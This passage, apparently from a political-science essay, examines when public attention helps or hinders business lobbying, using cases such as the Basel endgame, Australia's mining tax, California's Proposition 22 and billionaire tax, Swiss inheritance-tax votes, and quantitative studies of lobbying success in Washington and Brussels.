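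Keller (2018) argues in *Noisy business politics* that the lobbyists won by making the subject more prominent and widening the conflict, as Schattschneider would have advised the losing side to do, and that neither quiet politics nor capture of the regulators explains this success. Keller thinks the strategy works best when a campaign uses arguments that most people already consider legitimate, because opponents then struggle to mobilise anyone against, for example, credit for bakeries. Pagliari and Young, in *Leveraged Interests*, found something similar in several jurisdictions, where financial firms gained influence by tying their case to that of companies in other industries that a rule would affect indirectly.

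Part of this fits Culpepper's theory, since attention helps firms when most of the voters who care agree with them. But before the campaign, Germans who thought about bank capital were more likely to remember the bailouts. The banks seem to have changed what the issue was about, and a theory in which attention limits business has to explain when firms can do that.

It is less clear that the issue became salient in Culpepper's sense, meaning important to the average voter. The campaign certainly reached business associations, unions and members of parliament, but probably few Germans chose a party because of risk weights. The banks may have needed only enough publicity to make politicians think that local firms were following the issue.

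The warning is hard to check. In 2019 the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, found that the Basel reforms had done no material and lasting damage to small firms' finance in general. But European banks already had the discount by then, so it isn't possible to tell from this finding what would have happened without the discount.

### The Basel endgame

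American banks ran a similar campaign ten years later. In July 2023, four months after Silicon Valley Bank failed, Barr proposed rules to implement the last part of Basel III, which the Basel Committee had agreed on in 2017. Bankers called this last part the "endgame". The plan covered every bank with at least $100 billion in assets and would have raised the largest banks' capital requirements by about 20%.

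Bank lobby groups bought television advertisements, some shown during American football games, warning that the proposal would make mortgages and small-business loans more expensive. As in Germany, the banks presented a cost to themselves as a cost to other people. Some housing and civil rights groups separately worried about how the proposal treated mortgages with small down payments. Asharq Al-Awsat reports that the banks got Republicans and dozens of Democrats in Congress to press the Federal Reserve to reconsider.

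In September 2024 Barr said he would cut the increase for the largest banks to 9%. Donald Trump won the presidency that November, before the regulators issued a revised plan. Barr gave up his post as head of supervision early in 2025, saying he wanted to avoid a legal fight with Trump, but he remained on the Federal Reserve's board. Michelle Bowman took over the supervision post.

Bowman's proposals of March 2026 would reduce capital requirements by 4.8% for the largest banks, 5.2% for the next group and 7.8% for smaller ones, according to Federal Reserve staff estimates reported in *Regulators release proposals to ease bank capital requirements* (2026) in the bankers' association's own ABA Banking Journal. A large bank that must now have $100 billion of capital would have needed about $120 billion under the first plan and $109 billion under Barr's revision, but would need about $95 billion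 under Bowman's. Mondaq's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026) adds that many banks with more than $100 billion in assets would no longer have to use the more demanding calculation method that the 2023 plan prescribed for them.

The simplest explanation is a change of government. Trump has appointed four of the board's seven members, and Republicans usually favour lighter bank regulation. This explains the cut better than it explains the retreat of 2024, which happened under a Democratic president. The board also voted six to one to put the 2026 proposals out for public comment. Lisa Cook and Philip Jefferson, both appointed by Democratic presidents, voted in favour but said they would judge the final rules on their merits. Barr voted against, warning that the proposals would make the financial system riskier.

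Supporters of the change say that high requirements for ordinary lending push that lending towards firms outside the regulated banking system. If they are right, a public-spirited regulator might have made some of the same changes without lobbying. Macartney, Howarth and James (2020), in *Bank Power and Public Policy since the Financial Crisis*, warn that scholars too readily treat an outcome that suits banks as evidence that banks captured the regulator. The banks' 2023 campaign is better evidence of their influence than the content of the 2026 proposals, because Barr had wanted a much larger increase and scaled it back while the banks were lobbying him.

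Advertising during a football game is unusual for quiet politics, but there is little sign that many Americans voted on the issue of capital requirements. The advertisements may have worked mainly on members of Congress, who could imagine constituents complaining about mortgages. If so, the banks benefited from publicity without the public paying close attention.

The banks' remaining worry is that a later board could reverse this one's decisions. Before the midterm elections of November 2026, Asharq Al-Awsat reported that most bank executives wanted a quick vote backed by both parties' appointees, because a bipartisan rule would be harder to undo. A few preferred to press for further cuts, at the risk of losing Democratic support. Bowman had told Congress in June that her treatment of the extra capital charge on the largest banks was already a compromise.

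The advocacy group Better Markets has tried to make the process more public by suing the Federal Reserve and Bowman, alleging that she met secretly with the heads of Wall Street banks to manipulate the proposals. Perera (2026) reported on 17 November, in *Fed Says Better Markets' Capital Rule Bias Suit Is Premature*, that the defendants had asked the judge to dismiss the case because the rules were still pending. Two weeks later, Bowman told Congress that she expected the board to adopt the rules by the end of the year (Schroeder, 2026, *Bowman*).

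## Public campaigns that business has won

The American banks that advertised during football games mainly needed to worry members of Congress. In Australia, California and Switzerland, companies and their owners have had to persuade voters, and have won on taxes and employment rules that were national or state-wide news.

### The Australian mining tax

On 2 May 2010 Australia's Labor prime minister, Kevin Rudd, announced a 40% tax on the "super profits" of mining companies. These were the profits left after a company had covered its costs and earned a return equal to the interest on long-term government bonds. Companies would also pay company tax on the remainder, at a planned rate of 28%, so the government would have taken 56.8 cents of each extra dollar of super profit. In exchange it offered credits for losses and for the royalties that mines paid to the states.

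The government was willing to discuss the details of the Resources Super Profits Tax privately with the industry. As Gilding, Merlot and colleagues point out in *Media framing of the Resources Super Profits Tax*, the companies instead campaigned publicly against the whole tax. Private talks could have improved the tax for them, but they wanted to stop it.

London Mining Network's *HOW much does it cost to bring down a prime minister?* (2011) cites newspaper figures that put the industry's spending at just over A$22 million in about six weeks. The Minerals Council, the main industry association, spent A$17.2 million of this, BHP Billiton A$4.2 million, Rio Tinto about A$0.5 million and an association of smaller companies about A$0.3 million. The Minerals Council of Australia (2019) confirms its share in a list of its declarations to the electoral commission, which include A$14 million for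 broadcasting.

The miners had more money in reserve, perhaps as much as A$100 million, but the government was also well funded. Business News' *Lobbyists pitched industry view against gov’t* reports that the government had an advertising budget of A$38 million, though it may not have spent it all by the time Rudd fell.

The mining industry warned that the tax would stop new mines and that every Australian would suffer. According to Rudd (2020), in *How Mitch Hooke Axed the Mining Tax and Climate Action*, the industry's television advertisements ran about 33 times a day at their height, and the industry called the tax a "hand grenade" for retirement savings. Rudd is not a neutral source, but the claim about savings was one-sided, because the government planned to use some of the revenue to support larger pension contributions.

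Gilding and colleagues examined 331 stories about the tax in nine newspapers and found 753 arguments for or against it. Opponents made 530 of them, or 70%. The most common was that the tax would reduce investment in mining. Arguments about fairness, which Rudd had put at the centre of his case, made up only 16% of the total, and some of those came from miners who said they already paid enough.

Other companies did little to help the government, although the plan included a cut in their tax. In newspapers, businesspeople from outside mining and finance made 39 arguments against the mining tax and 10 in favour. These figures show that the government had few prominent allies, though readers may not have believed the arguments.

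On 24 June, Labor MPs replaced Rudd with his deputy, Julia Gillard. She stopped the government's advertising and asked the companies to do the same. The Minerals Council suspended its campaign immediately, Collins reports in *Mining magnates triumph over commies, gooses and Kevin Rudd*. The government then negotiated confidentially with the largest mining companies and announced a different tax on 2 July.

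### The replacement and its revenue

The new Minerals Resource Rent Tax covered only iron ore and coal. Its effective rate was 22.5%, and miners with annual mining profits below A$75 million did not have to pay, according to the Australian government's Office of Impact Analysis. With company tax at 30%, the government would take about 46 cents of each extra dollar of taxable mining profit.

| | Original tax | Replacement |
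|---|---|---|
| Rate before company tax | 40% | 22.5% |
| Resources covered | Most non-renewable resources | Iron ore and coal |
| Revenue expected over five years | A$49.5 billion | A$26.5 billion |
| Net revenue by July 2014 | None, never introduced | A$340 million |

The revenue figures come from the Australian Treasury's *Repeal of the Minerals Resource Rent Tax* (2014), a press release by a government that wanted to abolish the tax. Even so, the A$340 million raised in two years was only about 3 percent of the A$10.5 billion first forecast for that period.

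Volatile commodity prices explain part of the shortfall, and an obscure deduction may explain much of the rest. *Bills Digest no. 27 2013–14* (Dale, Swoboda and colleagues, 2013) describes how companies could deduct either the accounting value or the market value of mines they already owned when Rudd announced the first tax. Suppose a mine cost A$1 billion to build and was worth A$5 billion by 2010 because investors expected very high profits from it. Its owner could choose the market value and shelter A$5 billion of profit from the tax, including most of the super profits the tax was supposed to reach.

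The economist Ross Garnaut, who helped devise this kind of tax in the 1970s, told a Senate inquiry that letting companies deduct the market value of established mines almost by definition gave away the revenue from them. The Minerals Council defended the deduction as protection for investors who had built mines before anyone proposed the tax. In 2013 Rio Tinto, BHP Billiton and Xstrata told senators that they had potential tax reductions of roughly A$12 billion, A$10 billion and A$11 billion, respectively, not yet entered on their balance sheets.

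The advertising campaign stopped the first tax, but the companies secured much of the benefit in private talks about how to value a mine, a subject few voters would have known what to ask about.

The conservative opposition promised to repeal the tax in the 2010 and 2013 elections and won the second. In July 2014 the Senate agreed to abolish it only if the government kept the spending measures linked to it, some of which went to low earners and small businesses. The government refused. According to Mining Weekly's *MRRT to be axed as Abbot government makes repeal deal*, the government later secured the votes through a deal with six senators from outside the main parties, including members of the party led by Clive Palmer, a mining businessman.

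### Why the threat to investment worked

Mining companies have limited means of threatening a government, because they can't move iron ore deposits to another country. They can only decline to build new mines. In theory, a tax on super profits shouldn't stop them from building a mine that would be worth building without it, since a company pays the tax only after earning an ordinary return.

The companies won anyway. Bell and Hindmoor (2014), in *The Structural Power of Business and the Power of Ideas*, conclude that business power is "shaped subjectively and inter-subjectively". In their account, a threat to withhold investment works when ministers and voters believe it, whether or not the investment is at risk. The companies' advertising, a form of instrumental power, made their structural power effective by giving voters a reason to believe the threat. A government close to an election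 had to take account of voters' fears even if its own economists did not share them.

On this argument, a threat to jobs may gain strength from publicity, because frightened voters can punish a minister and a lobbyist can't.

Marsh (2014), in *The Political Power of Big Business*, argues that Bell and Hindmoor only partially explain the mining tax because they use only part of Charles Lindblom's work. Lindblom, the American political scientist who wrote the classic account of business's privileged position, also argued that business shapes what citizens want. On that view, the campaign against the tax succeeded partly because Australians had long heard that what was good for mining was good for the country.

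Rudd's fall is weaker evidence of the miners' power than it looks. In *Mining industry claims triumph over Henry tax as Rudd goes*, The Independent attributed it to his retreat from a promise to introduce carbon trading, and thought a higher levy on mining was still popular with many Australians. In *The real political power Down Under*, the same newspaper reported that around half the public sided with the miners. If the voters who care about an issue are evenly split, a politician loses no support overall by siding with the firms, however many of those voters there are. Labor could therefore weaken the tax without losing much support. Judging how much the advertising achieved would also require knowing what the public thought before it began.

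The industry's unity also mattered. According to *The power of hope* (2016), the government followed Treasury advice that assumed small mining companies would weigh their interests dispassionately. But within days the small companies had joined the large ones in a common front, because their owners and investors hoped for extraordinary profits, however unlikely. The front broke up once the largest companies had their deal. The smaller companies' association ran its own advertisements during the August election campaign, but the Minerals Council had already withdrawn, along with most of the money.

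### Proposition 22

Assembly Bill 5, a California law that took effect in January 2020, required companies, including ride-hailing and delivery companies, to treat workers as employees unless they could show that the workers were free from the company's control, did work outside its usual business and had an independent trade. The second condition was especially hard for ride-hailing companies to meet, because driving passengers is central to their business. Employees in California are entitled to protections such as a minimum wage, overtime pay and unemployment insurance, and Uber and Lyft had built their businesses on drivers they did not treat as employees.

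In August 2020 a judge ordered the two companies to comply. They said they would have to suspend their services in the state, but an appeal court postponed the order hours before the planned shutdown. By then they and the delivery companies DoorDash, Instacart and Postmates had put their own law on the November ballot. Proposition 22 declared app-based drivers to be independent contractors and gave them some benefits in return, such as accident insurance, help with health insurance for those who drove enough hours, and guaranteed earnings of 120% of the local minimum wage.

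The guarantee covered only "engaged time", from accepting a job to completing it. Drivers also spend time waiting for the next request, and they pay for their own cars. Ken Jacobs and Michael Reich, of the University of California, Berkeley, estimated in 2019 that the guarantee was really worth $5.64 an hour. The companies disputed this and said that most drivers would earn far more. To judge the promise, voters had to know the definition of engaged time as well as the percentage.

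The companies spent about $205 million, and their opponents, mostly unions, about $20 million. The companies' campaign stressed that drivers wanted flexible hours and that passengers would face higher prices and longer waits if the measure failed. The companies also reached people without buying advertisements. Uber sent its customers messages through its app, and Instacart asked some of its workers to put campaign stickers in shopping bags. Drivers sued Uber that October because its app kept showing them messages supporting the measure, which they saw as illegal pressure from the company that gave them work.

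Surveys by Berkeley's Institute of Governmental Studies found 39% in favour of the proposition and 36% against in September, and 46% in favour and 42% against in late October. On 3 November, almost 59% voted for it. Joe Biden, who opposed it, won 63% of the state's presidential vote that day, so several million of his supporters must have sided with the companies rather than with him or the state's Democratic Party.

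Unions and drivers challenged the result in court. They argued that the state constitution gave the legislature alone unlimited power over compensation for injured workers, so an initiative could not remove drivers from that system. The California Supreme Court unanimously rejected this argument on 25 July 2024.

The companies had also tried to make their victory hard to undo. Proposition 22 required a seven-eighths majority in each house of the legislature for any amendment, and it counted a law on collective bargaining for drivers as an amendment. An appeal court struck out the provision on collective bargaining in 2023, so the legislature could pass such a law by an ordinary majority. In October 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law letting ride-hailing drivers, but not delivery drivers, form unions and bargain over pay while remaining contractors. Uber and Lyft dropped their opposition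 in a deal that also cut the insurance they had to carry for accidents caused by uninsured drivers.

The companies tried to repeat the strategy in Massachusetts, but in 2022 the state's highest court removed their measure from the ballot. Two years later, they settled a case brought by the state's attorney general, agreeing to pay $175 million and to give drivers at least $32.50 an hour for time spent on rides.

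### Customers as allies

Culpepper and Kathleen Thelen had already described an advantage of this kind in *Are We All Amazon Primed?* (2020). Some companies become how a large part of the population usually gets goods, services or information. People arrange their daily lives around these companies and may see a regulation that threatens the service as a threat to themselves. Politicians expect this reaction and hesitate to regulate, so the company benefits before it lobbies anyone. Culpepper and Thelen call this platform power, and they distinguish it from instrumental and structural power because it depends on consumers' loyalty, not on donations or investment.

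This changes the original theory considerably. Managers in the takeover cases benefited because voters were not thinking about the issue, whereas a platform can benefit from voters' attention as long as they think as customers. Culpepper and Thelen expect a platform's power to weaken when events make people see themselves as citizens instead. In 2018, for example, the public learned that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on millions of Facebook users for political purposes. Facebook was as convenient as before, but its users now had reason to worry about their privacy and about elections.

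Proposition 22 fits the argument well, since a vote for the companies was also a vote to keep the service as it was. But the vote can't show how much customers' loyalty to the service contributed, because the companies outspent their opponents by ten to one.

Two years later, Lyft backed another California ballot measure and lost. Proposition 30 would have added 1.75 percentage points to the tax on incomes above $2 million, mainly to help people buy electric cars and to install chargers. State rules would soon require ride-hailing companies to use electric cars for most of their trips. Fox Business' *California voters reject a tax-the-rich ballot measure in midterm elections* (2022) reports that Lyft gave at least $45 million to the campaign and that about 59% of voters rejected the measure. Newsom appeared in an advertisement that called the measure a scheme by one company to divert tax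 revenue to itself.

In 2020 Lyft told its passengers that they might lose their rides, but they had no particular reason to fear the failure of Proposition 30. The Star Tribune's *California voters reject tax on rich for more electric cars* reports that the company had help from most major environmental groups in the Proposition 30 campaign. Having many satisfied customers seems to help a firm mainly when it can show them what they would lose.

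### Swiss votes on inherited wealth

Swiss voters had ignored the warnings of business associations when they approved Thomas Minder's rules on executive pay in 2013. On 14 June 2015 they voted on a federal inheritance tax of 20% on the part of an estate above 2 million francs. Two-thirds of the revenue would have gone to the state pension system and the rest to the cantons.

The tax would have affected few families, but 71% voted against it. Patrick Emmenegger and Paul Marx examined the campaign in *The Politics of Inequality as Organised Spectacle* (2019). According to Culpepper's account of their findings, business associations overwhelmingly opposed the tax and argued that it would kill small and medium-sized firms. Newspapers took up this argument, which helped turn opinion against the initiative.

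The initiative's text made the argument easier to make. It provided for relief for family firms and farms that the heirs kept going for at least ten years, but left parliament to decide how much. Supporters could not tell the owner of a joinery what his children would pay. Business associations could suggest that the children might have to sell the workshop, and nobody could prove them wrong before the vote. Campaigns did not have to disclose their spending at the time, so it is hard to separate the effect of the argument from the effect of the spending.

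The youth wing of the Social Democrats tried again with a tax aimed at far fewer people. It proposed taking 50% of any inheritance or gift above 50 million francs and spending the money on climate policy. The threshold was too high to affect an ordinary family firm, so opponents spoke instead of large family companies and of taxpayers who would move abroad. Peter Spuhler, the main owner of the train maker Stadler Rail, said publicly that he might have to leave. The government warned that departures could cost the state more than the tax raised. On 30 November 2025, 78% voted no.

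Morgan and Ibsen describe research by André Mach and colleagues on how Swiss business has come to rely on a "rhetoric of fear" about investment and jobs. They contrast this with Britain's 2016 referendum on European Union membership, when many large companies gave similar warnings. Supporters of leaving and much of the press dismissed these as "Project Fear". British firms were also divided, and some owners campaigned to leave.

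Such warnings do not always persuade Swiss voters. In March 2024 they approved an extra monthly pension payment each year, although business associations said the country couldn't afford it. Almost all of them expect to draw a pension and hardly any to inherit 50 million francs, and they seem readier to accept a proposal's economic risk when it would put money in their own pockets.

### Spending for and against ballot measures

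In *The Populist Paradox* (1999), the political scientist Elisabeth Gerber compared contributions and results for 168 ballot measures in eight American states. Business and professional groups had considerable success blocking measures they opposed, but much less passing measures they wanted. Measures that drew most of their support from citizens' groups passed more often.

A voter who is unsure about a ballot measure can vote no and keep the status quo. Opponents need to raise only one serious doubt, about cost or an unclear clause, and different voters can have different doubts. Supporters have to persuade a majority to accept the whole text, including its weakest provision. When a company sponsors a measure, opponents can also use the sponsorship as an argument against it, as Lyft found.

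Raw results can mislead, because companies spend most when they expect a close vote or a strong opponent. A campaign that would have lost by 30 points without money may spend heavily and lose by 10, and a simple comparison makes the money look useless. John de Figueiredo, Chang Ho Ji and Thad Kousser tried to allow for this in *Financing Direct Democracy* (2011), a study of Californian initiatives from 1976 to 2004. They found that spending helps a measure's supporters as well as its opponents. Gerber's results show what business usually achieves, but they don't measure how many votes an extra million dollars buys.

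| California measure | What its main business backers wanted | Spent for that side | Spent against it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposition 16, June 2010 | Make it harder for towns to set up public electricity suppliers | $46 million | About $0.1 million | Failed, 47% to 53% |
| Proposition 22, 2020 | Keep drivers as contractors | $205 million | $20 million | Passed, 59% to 41% |
| Proposition 27, 2022 | Legalise online sports betting | About $170 million | Over $200 million | Failed, 18% to 82% |
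| Proposition 30, 2022 | Tax high incomes to pay for electric cars | At least $45 million | Tens of millions | Failed, 41% to 59% |

Proposition 16 is the clearest case of money alone failing to win a campaign. The energy company Pacific Gas and Electric supplied nearly all the funds for its side and outspent its opponents by several hundred to one. Voters in much of the area it served rejected its proposal, even though they knew the company from their bills.

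In the campaign over sports betting, companies such as DraftKings and FanDuel faced Native American tribes whose casinos would have lost business. Wealthy opponents also paid to defeat Proposition 30. Hirneisen's *California voters reject tax hike on millionaires to fund EV incentives* quotes the measure's supporters, who complained that polls had shown a majority in favour until thirty of the world's richest people spent tens of millions of dollars. In each campaign both sides paid for advertising, and the side that wanted to keep existing law won.

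Proposition 22 departs from Gerber's pattern, since the companies paid to pass it. But the companies had not applied the existing law, Assembly Bill 5, to their drivers, so a yes vote kept the service as it was and a no vote might have ended it. This gave their yes campaign the advantage that the no side usually has.

### California's billionaire tax

In November 2026 Californians voted on a tax that would have fallen on perhaps 200 to 250 people. Proposition 40 proposed a one-time 5% tax on the wealth of anyone worth more than $1 billion who had lived in the state on 1 January 2026. Its main sponsor, a union of healthcare workers, wanted most of the money to replace federal health funding that Congress had cut. Supporters expected the tax to raise $100 billion. CBS News reports that a Stanford University study put the likely figure at about $30 billion, partly because some of the richest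 residents had already left.

The opposing committee, Building a Better California, raised more than $333 million. According to Ynetnews' *The 'Avengers' won*, the money came from around 80 donors, including $102 million from the Google co-founder Sergey Brin and more than $40 million from the company's former chief executive Eric Schmidt. Donors or their representatives held a call every Tuesday to review polls and advertisements. The organisers knew that Californians had little sympathy for billionaires, so they featured emergency workers and local organisations in the advertising instead.

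Opponents of California's proposed billionaire tax outspent supporters by ten to one, and 52% of voters rejected it, according to WFTV's *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback*. Voters also narrowly approved Proposition 42, which the committee opposing the tax supported. It bans new state taxes on financial assets, business interests and intellectual property, as well as retroactive taxes. The legislature can't repeal it without another popular vote.

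The money quite plausibly decided the result, since it would have flipped if just over 2% of those voting had changed sides. Opposition to taxing the rich does not fully explain the outcome, because on the same day the same voters made an existing tax increase on incomes above $371,000 permanent. Voters in Washington state upheld a 9.9% tax on household income above $1 million, and Colorado adopted higher rates for high earners. Campaigns on those two measures spent far less.

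But the measures also taxed different things. An income tax takes part of what someone has received, while a wealth tax may require the founder of a private company to pay tax on shares he can't easily sell. Newsom opposed Proposition 40, as did teachers' and doctors' organisations and the Democrat about to succeed him. Many Democratic voters trusted these opponents, who may have persuaded more of those voters than the advertisements did. Opposition from parts of organised labour also hurt the measure.

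The threat to leave the state was also more credible than the Australian miners' threat to stop investing. Brin had moved to Nevada before the date that determined who owed the tax. The Stanford study estimated that he and others who had left took about $540 billion with them, or 30% of the wealth of California's billionaires. Supporters, including the economists Daron Acemoglu and Joseph Stiglitz, replied that the state had attracted more venture funding since the proposal appeared. A one-time tax based on where people lived on a past date gives them a reason to leave afterwards only if they expect another. Opponents needed voters to expect a second tax, and supporters' statements about returning to the ballot in 2028 may now make that easier to believe.

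### How far these wins count against the theory

The winning campaigns shifted attention from those who would pay to others who might also be harmed. Mining companies talked about every Australian's savings, Uber about passengers and flexible work, Swiss business associations about small firms, and billionaires about the state budget. German banks had earlier done the same by talking about credit for local companies. This shift is harder to make when the issue is a manager's bonus.

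The businesses that won were also mostly united, at least until the vote or the first deal, while the unions or parties on the other side were sometimes divided. In most of these cases, voters could keep a familiar arrangement by siding with business. Money helped turn these advantages into votes, but Pacific Gas and Electric lost despite having plenty of it.

None of the cases clearly shows united firms winning when most voters who cared about the issue opposed them. In the referendums, a majority sided with business on voting day. In Australia, opinion appears to have been split roughly evenly.

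But business campaigns may have produced some of these majorities, as the Swiss evidence and the narrow Californian result suggest. If so, greater public attention does not simply reduce business power on issues where many voters have no settled view and firms can present their own loss as everyone's. Firms still need the public's agreement when an issue attracts attention, which they rarely need for a rule on preference shares, but their wealth gives them a better chance of getting it.

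Public victories cost more than quiet ones. The Dutch companies that kept their takeover defences needed an association and some committee seats, while Proposition 22 cost about $20 for every vote in its favour. But the cost need not deter firms when much more money is at stake. If the billionaire tax would have raised $30 billion, a $333 million campaign was worthwhile for the donors as a group even if it raised the chance of defeating the tax by only about 1.1 percentage points.

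Most of these companies campaigned publicly because they were losing elsewhere. California's legislature had already passed Assembly Bill 5, and Rudd had announced his tax without the miners' agreement. The companies might well have preferred their position before the public was paying attention, when most Australian mines paid no special national tax on top of company tax and Uber guaranteed its drivers no minimum earnings. The ride-hailing companies had to offer drivers such a guarantee to get Proposition 22 passed, and Australia's miners briefly had to accept a weaker tax.

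The wealthy opponents of Proposition 40 are now better protected from a wealth tax than they were before the campaign. California had no such tax then, and now its legislature cannot introduce one on financial assets. Anyone who wants such a tax must first win another statewide vote, probably against some of the same donors.

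## Tests across many issues and later amendments to the theory

The takeover cases stand out because most of them drew so little public attention, and the campaigns over Australia's mining tax and California's Proposition 22 stand out because they were so expensive. Cases chosen because they stand out can show how attention affects business power, but not how often it does. A defender of the theory could cite Swiss executive pay and the British bank reforms, while a critic could cite the mining tax and Proposition 22.

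Even randomly chosen cases can mislead if there are only a few. Suppose that business wins 60% of all quiet fights and 40% of all noisy ones, which is consistent with the theory. A researcher who draws five of each will find at least as many business wins among the noisy fights as among the quiet ones 37% of the time. With a hundred of each, that happens less than 1% of the time.

### Unity and money in Washington

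Smith (2000), in *American Business and Political Power*, studied issues on which American firms were united. He treated a US Chamber of Commerce position as a sign of unity, because the Chamber has members in every industry and tends to avoid subjects that divide them. This gave him more than 2,000 issues from four decades of Congress. He measured success by whether Congress did what the Chamber wanted, and an issue's prominence by its news coverage.

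The issues that united business, such as tax rates and pollution, also attracted the most coverage. Business did better in Congress when public opinion was more conservative and Republicans held more seats, while its campaign donations explained little of its success. Smith's results suggest that a law broad enough to alarm every firm will probably interest voters too, so unity may not be the strength that political scientists usually consider it.

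Takeover rules are an exception because they united managers but interested few voters. Smith would find few such issues with his method, because he starts from bills important enough for the Chamber to take a side. Smith's results therefore support Culpepper's account of noisy politics better than Culpepper's account of quiet politics.

For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues drew a broader sample of 98 issues by asking randomly selected Washington lobbyists what they had been working on. According to Penn State, where one of the researchers works, they also interviewed the opposing side and followed each issue for four years to see who got what they wanted. They measured salience partly by counting news stories, and most issues had very few.

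Policy did not change on about six in ten of these issues, and the side that spent more on lobbying won only about half the time. One failure was a campaign to repeal a 3% federal tax on telephone services. Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2007) describe the repeal in *Does Money Buy Power* as a proposal that seemed to have everything in its favour. Telecommunications companies strongly opposed the tax, and the House of Representatives voted 420 to 2 to end it. But President Clinton vetoed the spending bill that contained the repeal because of an unrelated budget dispute.

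Even if money hardly affects results on issues that few people follow, business may still be as strong in quiet politics as Culpepper claims. Wealthy interests may already have obtained favourable rules before the researchers started counting, and a firm that keeps such a rule for four years has succeeded even though policy has not changed. Firms also often opposed other firms, so the richer side's losses were not always defeats for business.

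*Assessing business advantage in Washington lobbying*, by Hojnacki, Marchetti and colleagues, uses the same 98 issues to compare how business does against different opponents. Hojnacki, Berry and colleagues conclude on the politics website Good Authority that business can get what it wants when nobody opposes it, or when its opponents can't fight every battle. Both conditions are more likely on an obscure issue, although an issue can lack organised opponents for reasons other than obscurity.

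Christine Mahoney, another political scientist, compared lobbyists' success with press coverage directly. According to cainhillier's *You (Probably) Don't Know How Pressure Politics Work*, among the American lobbyists she studied, 40% said they had fully achieved their goals when the press had published nothing about the issue, and none did when there were more than 50 stories. But she had only 65 American cases, and the figures cover all lobbyists, not just those who worked for firms. Coverage may therefore make full success harder for every lobbyist without shifting power away from business.

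### When business loses in Brussels

In *Interest group success in the European Union*, Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall (2015) measure partial success. They interviewed European Commission officials about 70 laws that the Commission had proposed between 2008 and 2010, and identified 112 issues on which lobbyists disagreed. For each issue, officials placed the lobbyists, the final outcome and the reversion point (the policy that would have applied without a new law) on a scale from 0 to 100. The data contain 1,043 lobbying positions, 651 of them held by firms or business associations.

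If *x* is the policy a lobbyist wants, *R* the reversion point and *O* the outcome, the lobbyist's success is

$$S = |x-R|-|x-O|.$$

In a dispute over tyre noise, manufacturers wanted no stricter limits, so their position was 0, the same as the reversion point. Environmental groups' position was 100, and the outcome was 75. The manufacturers therefore scored −75 and the environmental groups +75.

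The study compares business with citizen groups, whose causes are not directly related to their members' jobs. Citizen groups gained more than five points in 65% of cases, and business did so in 39%.

| Average success score | Business | Citizen groups |
|---|---|---|
| All issues | −1.8 | 25.2 |
| High conflict among lobbyists | −8.7 | 28.1 |
| Low conflict among lobbyists | 9.6 | 15.8 |
| European Parliament has full legislative powers | −2.6 | 30.8 |
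| Other procedures, mainly consultation of Parliament | 23.6 | 14.1 |

Dür and colleagues also estimated the effect of conflict while holding other factors constant, including lobbyists' expertise and their distance from the Commission's position. If *c* is the standard deviation of lobbyists' positions on an issue, their model puts the difference between business and citizen groups at about

$$17.0 - 0.97c.$$

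Business has an advantage when conflict (*c*) is below about 17.5, but the researchers could not reliably distinguish the two groups at low levels. At the average level of 37, business is about 19 points behind.

Business did no better when united. On issues where firms mostly agreed, they were 29 points behind citizen groups, compared with 21 points where firms disagreed more. The difference is too small to show that unity hurts business, but there is no sign that division explains its losses.

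Part of the gap between business and citizen groups comes from what each side wanted. A lobbyist who wants to keep the existing rule can't score above zero, and 36% of the business lobbyists were in this position. Excluding these cases did not change the main results.

The choice of baseline matters more. With the reversion point (having no law) set at 0, the median positions were 27 for business, 70 for the Commission and 100 for citizen groups, and the median outcome was 50. Compared with no law, that outcome is 50 points better for citizen groups and 4 points better for business. Compared with the Commission's position, it is 20 points better for business and 20 points worse for citizen groups. These medians need not describe any single issue, but they show that business can look weak in the study and still have obtained large concessions. Dür and colleagues chose the reversion point to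 assess the whole legislative process.

Conflict in this study means disagreement among lobbyists, who can disagree strongly about issues voters have never heard of, so it is only indirect evidence about salience. The direct measure of salience, a count of articles in five newspapers, had no significant relationship with success.

The model behind that finding tested whether coverage helped or hurt lobbyists in general, without testing whether it affected business differently from citizen groups. If coverage hurt firms and helped their opponents, the two effects could largely cancel out, so the finding may be weaker evidence against Culpepper than it seems.

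The study also included few really quiet proposals because, with six exceptions, the researchers chose only those that at least two of the five newspapers had mentioned. Two of the newspapers, *Agence Europe* and *European Voice*, were written for people who follow EU affairs professionally, so their coverage reflects interest in Brussels well but is a poor guide to what voters in Lisbon or Warsaw cared about.

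A later book, Dür, Marshall and Bernhagen's *The Political Influence of Business in the European Union*, concludes that business has no more influence on current EU policies than other interests do. It emphasises how public institutions help or hinder lobbyists. Business had an advantage when Parliament's role was limited, which fits this argument and suggests that who makes a decision may matter as well as how much public attention it gets.

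### Public opinion and lobbying success

Rasmussen, Mäder and Reher (2018), in *With a Little Help from the People?*, started from opinion surveys on 50 issues in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and Britain. They used news reports to identify what lobbyists wanted and compared this with the resulting policy. Lobbyists succeeded more often when the public supported them, although the size of the effect depended on how many others were lobbying. Public opinion made no difference for some of the groups whose influence people fear most. This exception matters because Culpepper's theory is about powerful groups.

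Whether the public wants something new also matters. Rasmussen, Binderkrantz and Klüver (2021), in *Organised interests in the media and policy congruence*, examined 160 proposed policy changes in Germany and Denmark that pollsters had asked voters about between 1998 and 2010. They followed each proposal until policy changed, or for up to four years. When most people wanted to keep the existing policy, the positions of organised interests did not affect whether the majority got its way. A majority that wanted change was less likely to get it without the support of most organised groups.

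Firms that already have the rules they want may be able to block changes that most of the public wants, though they may find it harder to impose new rules that are unpopular. This helps to explain why managers work so hard to keep existing takeover defences.

Both studies probably underrepresent quiet politics. Pollsters seldom ask about subjects on which they expect people to have no opinion, and news reports identify only the lobbyists who speak publicly. A firm that settled a definition with an official by telephone would not appear in either study.

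According to research on education policy described on the political science blog The Loop, politicians have to respond when voters care about an issue and largely agree on what they want. When voters care but disagree, they can put reform on the agenda, but the governing parties decide what it contains. Australian opinion on the mining tax seems to have been similarly divided.

### What the measures miss

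Counts of newspaper articles partly reflect what interests editors rather than voters. Surveys come closer to what Culpepper means by salience, but a question about the country's most important problem can't distinguish among the thousands of issues that hardly anybody names. Researchers studying low-salience issues often have only press counts to work with.

Success is also hard to measure because firms don't always ask for what they want. In the European study's terms, suppose that a firm wants no new law, so its true position and the reversion point are both 0. The outcome is 50, and the firm has lost 50 points. But if it expects to lose and tells officials that it would accept 40, a researcher who relies on its stated position calculates

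$$|40-0|-|40-50| = 30.$$

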